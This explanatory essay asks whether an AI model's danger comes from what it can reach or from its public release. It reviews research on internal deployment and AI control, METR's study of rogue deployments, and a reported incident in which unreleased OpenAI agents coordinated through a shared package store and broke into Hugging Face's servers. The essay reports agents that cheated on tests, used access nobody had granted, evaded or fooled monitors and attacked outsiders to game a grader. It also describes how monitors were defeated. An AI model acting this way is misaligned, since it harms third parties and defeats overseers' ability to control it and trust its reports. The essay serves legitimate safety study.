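# Whether an AI system's danger depends on what it can reach or on whether it has been released

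## What do "affordance" and "release" mean here?

A large AI model usually exists, and often does useful work, well before the public can use it. After training and testing it, the developer may use it for the company's own code and research before selling access to it or publishing it for download. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025).

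People who study the dangers of AI models disagree about how much release changes. Some think the danger comes from what a model can reach, such as files, networks, passwords, computing power and people who act on its output. A model that has all of these inside a company's data centre is already dangerous, they say, even if nobody outside has heard of it. Others think most of the danger comes with release, because many strangers can then use a model that was once limited to employees, and some of them want to do harm.

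The word "deployment" has made this disagreement harder to follow because people use it differently. In METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that tests AI models, an "undeployed" model is one the public cannot use. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) use "internal deployment" to mean making a system available only within the developer's own organisation. The same model can therefore count as undeployed in one text and deployed in the other. The terms "internal use" and "release" are plainer and keep the two situations apart.

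### The model and its set-up

Training produces a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which do nothing while stored on a disk. The model acts only when someone loads the weights onto enough computing hardware and gives it an input. That person also chooses the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call, its permissions, its computing budget, and any filters or monitors around it. All of this together is the set-up.

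The same model can be used as a chat assistant or as a coding agent. As a chat assistant, it receives a question from an office worker and returns text. If the worker asks how to wipe a customer database, the model can describe the command. As a coding agent (a program that lets the model repeatedly choose a step, carry it out with a tool and read the result), it has a terminal, the company's code and the passwords to the company's servers, so it can run the command. The model's weights are identical in both cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that connecting a model to an outside service can let it carry out an action it could otherwise only describe, without changing its weights. Kwon and Casper find the same contrast within AI companies. An external chatbot cannot execute code on the company's servers or alter its production systems, but an internal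 research system built from the same underlying model might do both.

The set-up also affects a model's skills. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the "AI system" as the unit to audit, meaning the weights plus such things as standing instructions and searchable databases. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a model with no skill at breaking into computers may show some once its instructions contain the manual for a piece of hacking software. So a safety test of the chat assistant is weak evidence about the safety of the coding agent.

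### Affordances, granted and reachable

The word "affordance" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the actions that an environment makes possible for a creature. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. Software designers later used the word for what a product offers its human user. In AI governance, it refers to what is available to the AI system itself. Sharkey and colleagues define available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has. In practice, this means anything a running system can use or affect, such as a tool, a network connection, a credential, or computing power. It also includes people. Sharkey and colleagues count a monitor and whoever is looking at it among the interfaces through which a model's output has effects,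 so even a chat assistant with no tools has an affordance in its reader.

Affordances do not change what the model has learned. They change how much of it the model can put to use, and Sharkey and colleagues separate three levels of ability to make this exact:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances whatever. A trained model in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, though nobody can talk to it.
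- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it currently has. A model that knows how to browse the web cannot browse without an internet connection.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do with further affordances that it is able to obtain from where it stands. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers, but can browse, could find a calculator online and get the sum right.

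The calculator is a harmless example of a general problem. A system's granted affordances are the things its operator allows it to use, but it may be able to reach a good deal more. Everything it can actually reach makes up its reachable affordances.

Part of the gap comes from enforcement. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines permissions as the authorisations a system has to act through its affordances, so an operator can leave a tool in place and still narrow what the system may do with it. But a written restriction does not by itself stop the system from acting. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can call from the actions it has authority to take. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a research agent may be technically able to compose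 a valid order to a stockbroker although its authority excludes placing orders. The same paper adds that instructing the agent not to trade may steer it but does not create an enforceable limit. A control outside the model has to block the order. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that fine-grained permissions remain uncommon in AI agents and that users tend to approve more access than the task needs, even though a weather tool, for instance, has no need to read private email.

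The rest of the gap exists because one affordance can lead to another. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous and very capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal where researchers type to it. It has few affordances, but if it can talk the researchers into connecting it to the internet, its reachable capabilities are large from the start. Access also changes for more ordinary reasons, such as an operator widening a system's job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that a system's limits on the first day are incomplete evidence of its limits later.

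Safeguards, as distinct from affordances, are measures that block, discourage or detect harmful actions, such as input and output filters, refusal training and monitoring. The two overlap somewhat. Sharkey and colleagues count guardrails among the factors that set a system's affordances, citing a rule that an agent must ask a human before it goes online. *AI Behind Closed Doors* discusses safeguards and affordances under separate headings, which seems better because they fail in different ways. A clever prompt can sometimes undo refusal training, because the model is still able to give the harmful answer, but a prompt can't create a missing network connection, though it might persuade a person to supply one. Released systems also tend to have more safeguards and fewer affordances than internal ones. Kwon and Casper describe external products with refusal training, content filters and narrow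 permissions, and internal systems with reduced safeguards and wider access, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. A comparison between an internal system and its public counterpart will therefore often involve differences in both safeguards and affordances.

### From training to open weights

Release status is a matter of who outside the developer may use the model. A model can pass through six stages:

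1. Training, in which the developer adjusts the weights.
2. Testing, in which staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, look for dangerous abilities and faults.
3. Internal use, in which the developer runs the model for its own work, including research and coding.
4. Restricted release, in which selected outside users get the model or its riskier functions.
5. A hosted public product, which anyone may use through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on machines the developer controls.
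6. Downloadable weights, which anyone may copy, run and modify. This is an open-weight model.

Only the last two stages are public release, though the literature on release divides the scale more finely. Models do not go through the stages in strict order. Testing overlaps with training, internal use continues after the product launches, and a model may stay at the third stage for its whole working life. Some stages are also easier to reverse than others. METR notes that if a company takes a model off its public interface or stops using it internally, the risks from that use stop too. But keeping a trained model's weights carries a risk of theft unless security is strong, even if the company never runs the model again. Once the weights are available for download, the developer cannot recall the copies.

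Affordances don't always grow along the same scale, because a model can already be running with tools during training, at stage one. In offline training, the developer fixes the data beforehand and the model produces predictions about it, so its outputs affect almost nothing in the world, however much it is learning. In online training, the model acts in an environment and learns from the results, so it needs something to act on. A coding agent trained this way needs code and a machine to run it on, and a chatbot trained on live conversations is in touch with people. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that online training resembles deployment, since in both cases a system may have extensive affordances and real consequences. METR likewise warns that a model pursuing unintended goals could cause trouble during training.

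### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about access and release tend to run together three claims:

- (a) A model can be dangerous without release.
- (b) Once affordances are fixed, release status adds nothing to the danger.
- (c) Release is the main multiplier of harm.

METR argues for (a) because thieves may steal an unreleased model, employees may misuse it, and the model may take harmful actions that nobody asked for. It does not argue for (b). It grants that testing before release is a sensible centrepiece if most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption, and that it can prevent many harms.

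The closest claim to (b) in the literature is Sharkey and colleagues' remark that the distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it reflects, imperfectly, the affordances available to a system. But their list of what determines affordances includes the number of people the system interacts with. If that number counts as an affordance, (b) is nearly true by definition. The version worth testing limits affordances to the things a given running system can use or affect, which makes (b) a bold claim about the world.

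Official European texts come close to (c) but don't fully match it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and it lists both access to tools and release strategies among the influences on those risks. The accompanying code of practice, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also lists dependence on reach as a characteristic of such risks. Neither text ranks release above the other factors.

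R(A, S) is the expected harm from a particular model with affordances A and release status S, with its safeguards held fixed. Claim (a) is that R(A, unreleased) is seriously large for some A. Claim (b) is that for any given A, R(A, S) is the same whatever S is. Claim (c) is that changing S from unreleased to public raises R by a large factor, and by more than other changes usually do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with broad access has a one per cent chance each year of causing a disaster while it stays inside the company, and a ten per cent chance once the public has it with the same access. One per cent is alarming, so (a) is true. Release multiplies the danger tenfold, which is consistent with (c). Since A stayed the same, (b) is false. Claim (c) is therefore compatible with (a) but contradicts (b).

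The usual mistake is to infer (b) from (a). If an unreleased model broke into another company's servers, that would establish (a) but would not be evidence for or against (b), because nobody would know how much more damage the same model might have done in public hands. Testing (b) requires comparing different groups of users while the model's affordances stay the same. Such comparisons are hard to find because release usually changes several things at once. Developers add safeguards for the public, and users attach their own tools.

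Combining release status with affordances gives four cases. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a scale for scoring affordances in simulated tests, from 1 for a purely advisory conversation to 10 for broad and direct power to act. The score depends on what the tester makes available, whether or not the model uses it. In the table below, "few" and "many" stand for the two ends of that scale. Claim (a) is about the top right cell. If (b) is correct, the two cells in each column are equally dangerous. If (c) is correct, going down a column generally adds more danger than going across a row.

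| | Few affordances | Many affordances |
|---|---|---|
| Not released | A new model that staff question in a text window, with no tools | A developer's research agent that edits the company's code and launches training runs |
| Released | A public chatbot that only answers in text | A public coding agent to which a customer has given a terminal and the passwords to its servers |

A model can also change cells without its developer deciding to move it. A customer who connects the public chatbot to a company's email moves it to the right. If a thief copies the weights of the model in the text window, the developer is no longer the only one who has it, and the thief can give it any tools they have.

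## Why do some researchers judge danger by access rather than release?

A developer's research agent can be editing the company's code and starting training runs months before any customer hears of the model behind it. People who judge danger by access have cases like this in mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI model does harm through actions, either its own or those of people who use its output.
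2. The harm a model does depends on its ability, its inclination and its affordances.
3. A model can have all three before anyone outside the developer may use it.
4. A model can therefore be dangerous without release.

This conclusion is claim (a), and it leaves open how much release adds.

Few people dispute that harm comes from actions. Even theft fits, because the harm comes from what the thief does with the weights afterwards.

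The role of inclination is easier to dispute, because a model that follows orders takes its inclination from whoever gives them. A chatbot with no aims of its own may still write a convincing fraud letter if a fraudster asks for one and the safeguards fail. Someone who thinks release matters most can accept that harm needs ability, inclination and affordances, but argue that an unreleased model usually lacks a user who wants to do harm. The public includes many such people, while a company employs few, if any.

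Most of the disagreement is about whether an unreleased model has the ability, affordances and inclination to cause harm. Ability is the easiest to show, since training produces it and tests can measure it. Affordances depend on how each company sets up its systems, which outsiders mostly can't see. Inclination is the hardest to show, because a model that breaks rules to pass a test may never break them to do anything worse.

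Researchers who work on AI control avoid that difficulty by assuming that a model may work against its developer and asking what its access would then let it do. This is a sensible way to plan security, but it does not show how likely a model is to work against its developer.

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris used the same assumption to question the common fear that a hostile AI would copy itself onto the internet. In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, he suggested that an AI running without authorisation inside its developer's own data centre might be a bigger problem than one that escapes. He uses "rogue deployment" for any case where a model runs without its usual safety measures, whether the model itself, an employee or a hacker starts it.

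Shlegeris reasoned that causing a catastrophe takes a lot of work. Unless an AI is far more capable than people, it would need to take a long series of suspicious steps, each giving the developer a chance to notice. Starting an unmonitored run of the model could take very few steps, and the model could then do the rest unobserved. Shlegeris was fairly optimistic that companies could stop a model's weights from leaving the company. He was less sure that they could prevent misuse of the weights inside it if the model's job gives it direct access to them and to plenty of computing power.

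He also saw an advantage in the internal case, because the company knows where its data centre is and can shut it down, whereas a copy on somebody else's machines is harder to stop. He offered the comparison tentatively and said that it depends on how much access the model's work requires. The danger he describes depends on what the model's internal copies can reach, whether the model is on sale to millions or unknown outside the company.

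### Theft, insiders and misaligned action

METR's January 2025 essay made the broader argument that a company can put people who have never bought anything from it at risk merely by possessing a powerful model or using it privately. The essay was aimed at the safety policies of the large AI companies, which centred on testing a model before its public release, as carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials. METR thinks this approach makes sense for products that mainly endanger their customers. A toy with a loose button, for example, can't choke a child before it leaves the factory. METR prefers to compare powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where security rules apply long before there is anything to sell.

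In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the news site Transformer that this was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers (*Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*).

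METR describes three routes to harm before release, and they are not equally convincing as reasons to worry about unreleased models in particular.

The first danger METR lists is theft of a model's weights, or of the research secrets needed to build a similar model. Testing the model before launch does little to prevent either. METR also calls training much less reversible than deployment, because a company that withdraws a product still has weights that a thief could take.

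Theft is also a danger for released models whose weights are secret. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) judge that stealing an internal model's weights is probably no easier than stealing a public model's, and possibly harder. They add that internal models will attract thieves more if they become much more capable than those the public can buy. The risk of theft therefore supports the claim that an unreleased model can be dangerous.

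The next route is misuse by insiders. METR expects that some employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and it doubts that society wants a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful AI. Transformer gives the examples of an employee who gets a model to hand its own weights to a foreign government and one who strips out the safety filters and has the model run a large cyberattack. Writing for Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that may deceive their developers, Stix and colleagues worry that a company whose AI greatly speeds up its own research might gradually gather enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions, without anyone outside noticing.

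The third is misaligned action, in which nobody asks for the harm. METR's examples include a model that sabotages further AI research, copies its weights off the company's hardware, or wins human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Stix and colleagues focus on the case where a developer unknowingly gives AI research to a system that is covertly pursuing its own goals. Such a system could gain resources through that work and might also influence the next model. Transformer suggests that a model could slightly alter some figures or steer researchers towards dead ends, which would be hard to tell from an honest mistake in a field where nobody yet knows the right answer.

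METR still says testing before release is probably necessary, since it can help prevent outsiders from using a company's model for cybercrime and limit the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Its main objection is that a test shortly before launch comes too late for a model that employees have already used for months. METR therefore asks companies to test models before widespread internal use and to forecast their abilities before training them.

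It also objects to secrecy. People who know that a company has a model able to produce photorealistic pictures of anything can be suspicious of the pictures they see, so keeping the model secret makes it easier for anyone misusing it inside the company to fool them.

### Why internal models often have more access

The argument about misuse and misaligned action depends on what a model can reach inside the company. Kwon and Casper find three general differences between internal and external set-ups, and add that outsiders learn much less about the internal ones.

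| | Offered to outside users | Used inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Refusal training, content filters and usage restrictions | Fewer safeguards, with tools such as code execution |
| Access | Metered and logged, through an interface with limited permissions | Staff may change the model's instructions or connect it to other tools and AI systems |
| Applications | Services for customers, with little access to sensitive company data | AI research, business strategy and detailed analysis of user data |
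| What outsiders see | User reports, independent research, press coverage | What the company chooses to disclose |

Companies have a good reason to make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which don't refuse requests. A researcher testing whether a model could help someone produce a dangerous virus learns little from a version that refuses to discuss it. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of one of its models in a trial of this kind. But anyone who gains access to such a version has no refusals to overcome.

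Internal models have different tools from released ones because of the work they do. According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models and the employees who use them often have access to private code, training systems, safety tests, weights and security controls.

Some of that access could weaken the checks on the model itself. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to review changes to its code, including the software that monitors AI agents. If the agent approves a faulty change to that software, it has affected its own supervision, whether or not it "meant" to. Kwon and Casper also argue that when AI systems call on other AI systems and modify the code those systems run on, a filter on one model's input or an occasional audit may miss problems that arise from several models working together.

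These are only tendencies, so a public coding agent with the passwords to a customer's servers may have more access than an internal model that only answers questions. Much of the evidence comes from partial disclosures and reasoning about incentives. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a large information gap and say that no public evidence settles whether companies apply less scrutiny to internal systems. The public evidence therefore shows that wide internal access is plausible and sometimes real, but not how common it is.

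The time when only the developer has the model also varies. For GPT-4 it was six months, and Delaney and colleagues think it has become shorter since. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, although OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. AI agents could get further with a complicated plan in a few weeks than a person could, because they can work day and night and a company can run many copies at once. Stix and colleagues expect some advanced systems will only ever be used internally.

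### How much AI research AI already does

AI research requires wider access than any other internal job, so the amount of it that companies give to their models roughly indicates what those models can reach. The available figures come largely from the companies themselves. According to Transformer, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80 per cent of its internal code, and OpenAI disclosed that it had increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold within six months. Neither figure shows what permissions the agents have or how carefully people check the results, since a model could write most of a company's code while a person approved every line.

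More recent evidence comes from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. People still ran the research and used the models largely as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The models behind the speed-up were unreleased, and Anthropic had built them over the previous six months.

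Employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. This number deserves much less weight than the estimate based on test scores because it comes from informal polls and interviews, which are poor evidence. METR (2026) itself reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own productivity accurately.

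The estimate of 1.9 also has problems. The test scores come from an index that Anthropic adapted from an outside one. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's wider conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

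In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So by mid-2026 there was good evidence that unreleased models were doing important work inside at least one developer, but much less evidence that they could have used that position to cause a disaster.

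### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues ask whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm, which they say requires all three. Means and motive correspond closely to ability and inclination in the argument above. Opportunity is slightly broader than affordances because it also covers the model's permissions and uses, and the monitoring around them. For example, two agents with identical tools have different opportunities if one company reads its agent's logs and the other doesn't.

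Delaney and colleagues apply the same test to employees. An insider's means include any help the internal model gives beyond what public models offer. If a chemist at the company can get the same answer from a public model, the internal model adds nothing to that chemist's means. Security vetting and past violations provide evidence about motive, and records of who can use which model provide evidence about opportunity. Delaney and colleagues are concerned with three outcomes, whether a person or the model causes them: sabotage of AI research, direct use for catastrophic harm such as a biological weapon, and unauthorised copying of the weights.

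Under this scheme, testers can't judge a system's danger by testing the model alone. They can learn a lot about its means and something about its motive by giving it tasks in a laboratory, but they have to look at a particular company to learn what the model could reach there.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the study drew on six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended challenges and records of past misbehaviour. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a hostile AI to test the company's monitoring.

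The results on means were uneven. Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their own progress, as in rewriting a program or finding security flaws. They did much worse when they had to exercise judgement, avoid notice or anticipate an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a careers-advice nonprofit's explanation of the study, gives an example of this weakness. Someone gave a model 5,000 dollars and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible, but it made no money in any of four attempts.

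METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or to look as though they had finished. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents. These came from company publications, private reports to METR and METR's own tests, so they show that such behaviour occurs at several companies but not how often.

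Task difficulty seems to greatly affect how often models cheat. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough, while companies publish much lower rates for their models in general. In a different test, the same model was told to use a particular AI service, found that the account had run out of credit, and went online to find a free substitute that nobody had granted it. The model could reach more than it had been granted, and the pressure to complete the task was enough to make it use that extra access.

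The worry is that an agent short of computing power might take more without permission simply to finish its work. That is a weaker motive than the one in stories about AI rebellions, and METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. An agent that steals an hour of computing time to pass a test may be a nuisance and not yet dangerous. But an access restriction has to withstand the attempt whatever the reason for it, and agents evidently do make such attempts.

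METR found that agents had real opportunities to misbehave. Employees often let an agent use their permissions without approving each step, so an agent working for a research scientist may be able to do much of what the scientist can. Some companies protected model weights more strongly. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to them, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known protection of this kind. Monitoring caught many real instances of bad behaviour, though its quality varied.

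METR concluded from this evidence that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. 80,000 Hours makes the stronger claim that models "have" the means, motive and opportunity. METR's "plausibly" fits the evidence better, because METR inferred what agents could do from tests, incidents and a human stand-in, and did not catch an agent running such a deployment.

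METR also concluded that agents could not hide a large operation from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. A small unauthorised run might need only some borrowed computing power and a gap in the monitoring, but a large operation has to keep running, and over time it leaves more traces in computing bills, network records and the agents' own written reasoning. Under investigation, all of those traces would have to be consistent, and one careless line could expose the agents.

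The agents METR tested were often careless, drawing attention to themselves and giving incoherent explanations. When METR showed Anthropic's best internal models 32 plans for defeating the company's monitoring, half of them sound and half flawed, the models did barely better than chance at telling them apart. David Rein, the METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic, estimated that the company would catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most, and could undo most of what it had done.

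That conclusion covers models from early 2026. METR expected more durable rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it planned to repeat the exercise. The protection it found came partly from good records and partly from the models' incompetence. Companies are working hard to remove that incompetence because it also makes the models less useful.

### Employees whom the company knows and watches

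A natural objection is that an AI company has few staff and knows who they are, so it can vet them, log their use of a model and dismiss those who abuse it. It can do little of this with millions of customers. Kwon and Casper similarly explain that companies accept weaker safeguards internally because they control the environment and their internal users aren't anonymous.

This is a good objection to the argument from insider misuse. If one person in a million would use a model to attack a hospital, a company with a few thousand employees probably hasn't hired that person, while a product with hundreds of millions of users probably has several hundred such customers. But this comparison works only if each person can do about the same amount of damage, and an employee with a helpful-only model and access to the company's systems can do things that no ordinary customer can. Senior leaders may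 also control the monitoring. Redwood Research includes them among those who might run a model without authority, for instance in a struggle with rivals or with a government.

The objection is much weaker when the concern is misaligned action by the AI. That risk depends on how many agents are running and what they can reach, and a single employee can start many agents. Even a thorough background check on that employee gives the company no information about what the agents will do with the employee's permissions.

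Monitoring the agents would help if the monitors were reliable. At Anthropic, the METR researcher playing a hostile AI disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But he was a skilled human, and METR noted that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and planning, as they can with a model that reasons in writing. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

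OpenAI's system had gaps too. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports on a trial in July and August 2026 in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined the company's internal safeguards. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its working safeguards, though the reviewers had not confirmed this. Monitoring has also failed in practice. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents that reached Hugging Face had been breaking through other systems for two months before anyone realised, and had also got into computers inside OpenAI.

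So far, investigators have usually been able to work out afterwards what an agent did. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning, because current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do. He worries that companies will keep trusting those records after models have become good enough to tamper with them.

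## Has a model that was never released done damage outside its developer?

Yes. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release led an attack on Hugging Face, running code on 41 of the company's servers and copying four private code repositories. No person had asked for the attack. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills internally, and the model broke into Hugging Face to help itself cheat on the test.

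Anthropic has since disclosed four other break-ins by its own models. These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before release, but not whether it would do more harm after release. Most of what is known about them comes from the companies responsible.

### Two months of warnings

The trouble began in training, where OpenAI's agents practise tasks on isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Many sandboxes have no internet connection, but the agents could still install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network and that many agents shared. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI describes how agents given impossible tasks began to use the store for other purposes.

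On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but found it could leave a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a file about proteins and left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found notes like this and added their own, until they had a working message board.

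The first known unauthorised contact with Hugging Face came on 13 May, when an agent with permission to use the internet tried to get the same protein file using a login token that a Hugging Face user had left exposed online. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens, created a repository on the site and set up a small relay for web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July attack. Also on 26 May, agents without permission to use the internet got online through Artifactory.

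OpenAI describes no damage from these early contacts, but they support METR's warning about trouble during training. The agents were doing routine office and research tasks, and nobody had told them to attack anything. The agent of 13 May had access to both the web and a stranger's account, although it had permission to search the web but not to use the account.

OpenAI then missed at least three chances to see what was happening. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to a hacking test called ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using Artifactory both to leave messages and to reach other machines, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

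On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Engineers investigating the next day found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. This also wiped the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the following day agents were online again.

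OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the early signs should have led to a faster response. Some staff knew about the message board in May and June, but the people leading the response on 5 July did not understand its significance. They repaired damaged software without realising that agents had been using it to work together.

Wiping the board also did not change the models. OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model trained while agents could still use the first message board. OpenAI later found that during a training run that contributed to this model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data they weren't supposed to. Training sometimes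 rewarded this behavior because it helped the agents finish their tasks.

### The attack of 11 to 13 July

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the filters it puts on its public products, to measure everything the models could do.

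Some of the tasks are probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. But the agents rarely gave up. In July, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, although OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there by the end of 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

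The attack developed over five days:

- **9 July:** Agents reached the internet and took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running. They later used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. Modal says that its own platform remained secure.
- **10 July:** An agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins that allowed changes to the site, and shared them on the message board.
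- **11 July:** Agents obtained confidential credentials from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.
- **12 July:** Agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of servers that a company manages together. They had got this far in under 13 hours from running code on a single server.
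- **13 July:** Agents altered a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached Hugging Face's live software. Hugging Face cut off their access the same day.

The agents took full control of at least one production server. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging platform. Most of the private data they are known to have copied related to hacking tests, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Some of it ended up in public areas of the site. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

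The known harm was still limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. The company also checked its published software and found it clean. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and work out what the intruder had seen. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

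### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose it was. It suggested that the system was either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Either way, it was assuming that the attacker was using a released model, which was reasonable but wrong.

When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with released commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The agents attacking it ran without those safeguards. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This is a small point in favour of release that would not be included in a count of harms.

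OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the attacker had obtained any OpenAI data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had continued to attack its own research systems. On 19 July, a security alert about unusual activity on those systems started the investigation that uncovered the agents' role.

The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its own systems. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

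By then the agents had created 22 administrator accounts on OpenAI's systems and were using 311 Artifactory repositories for messages. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and, over the following days, shut down the research model and locked away its weights. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

OpenAI says that the monitors it already used on many training runs and most internal coding agents would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but they were not running on this test. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it afterwards, using monitors it had since improved and knowing what to look for.

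### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation when it first admitted responsibility. But after reading the agents' messages and written reasoning, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automatic marker would also check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way, so they looked for a general way to fool the marker. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the marking worked.

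Hundreds of agents spent days attacking another company to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

This makes the motive look less like a plan to gain power and more like the cheating that METR had seen on other hard tasks. It still isn't entirely reassuring, because the agents were trying to satisfy an imaginary examiner and so had no obvious point at which to stop, as they would have if they had only wanted to find an answer.

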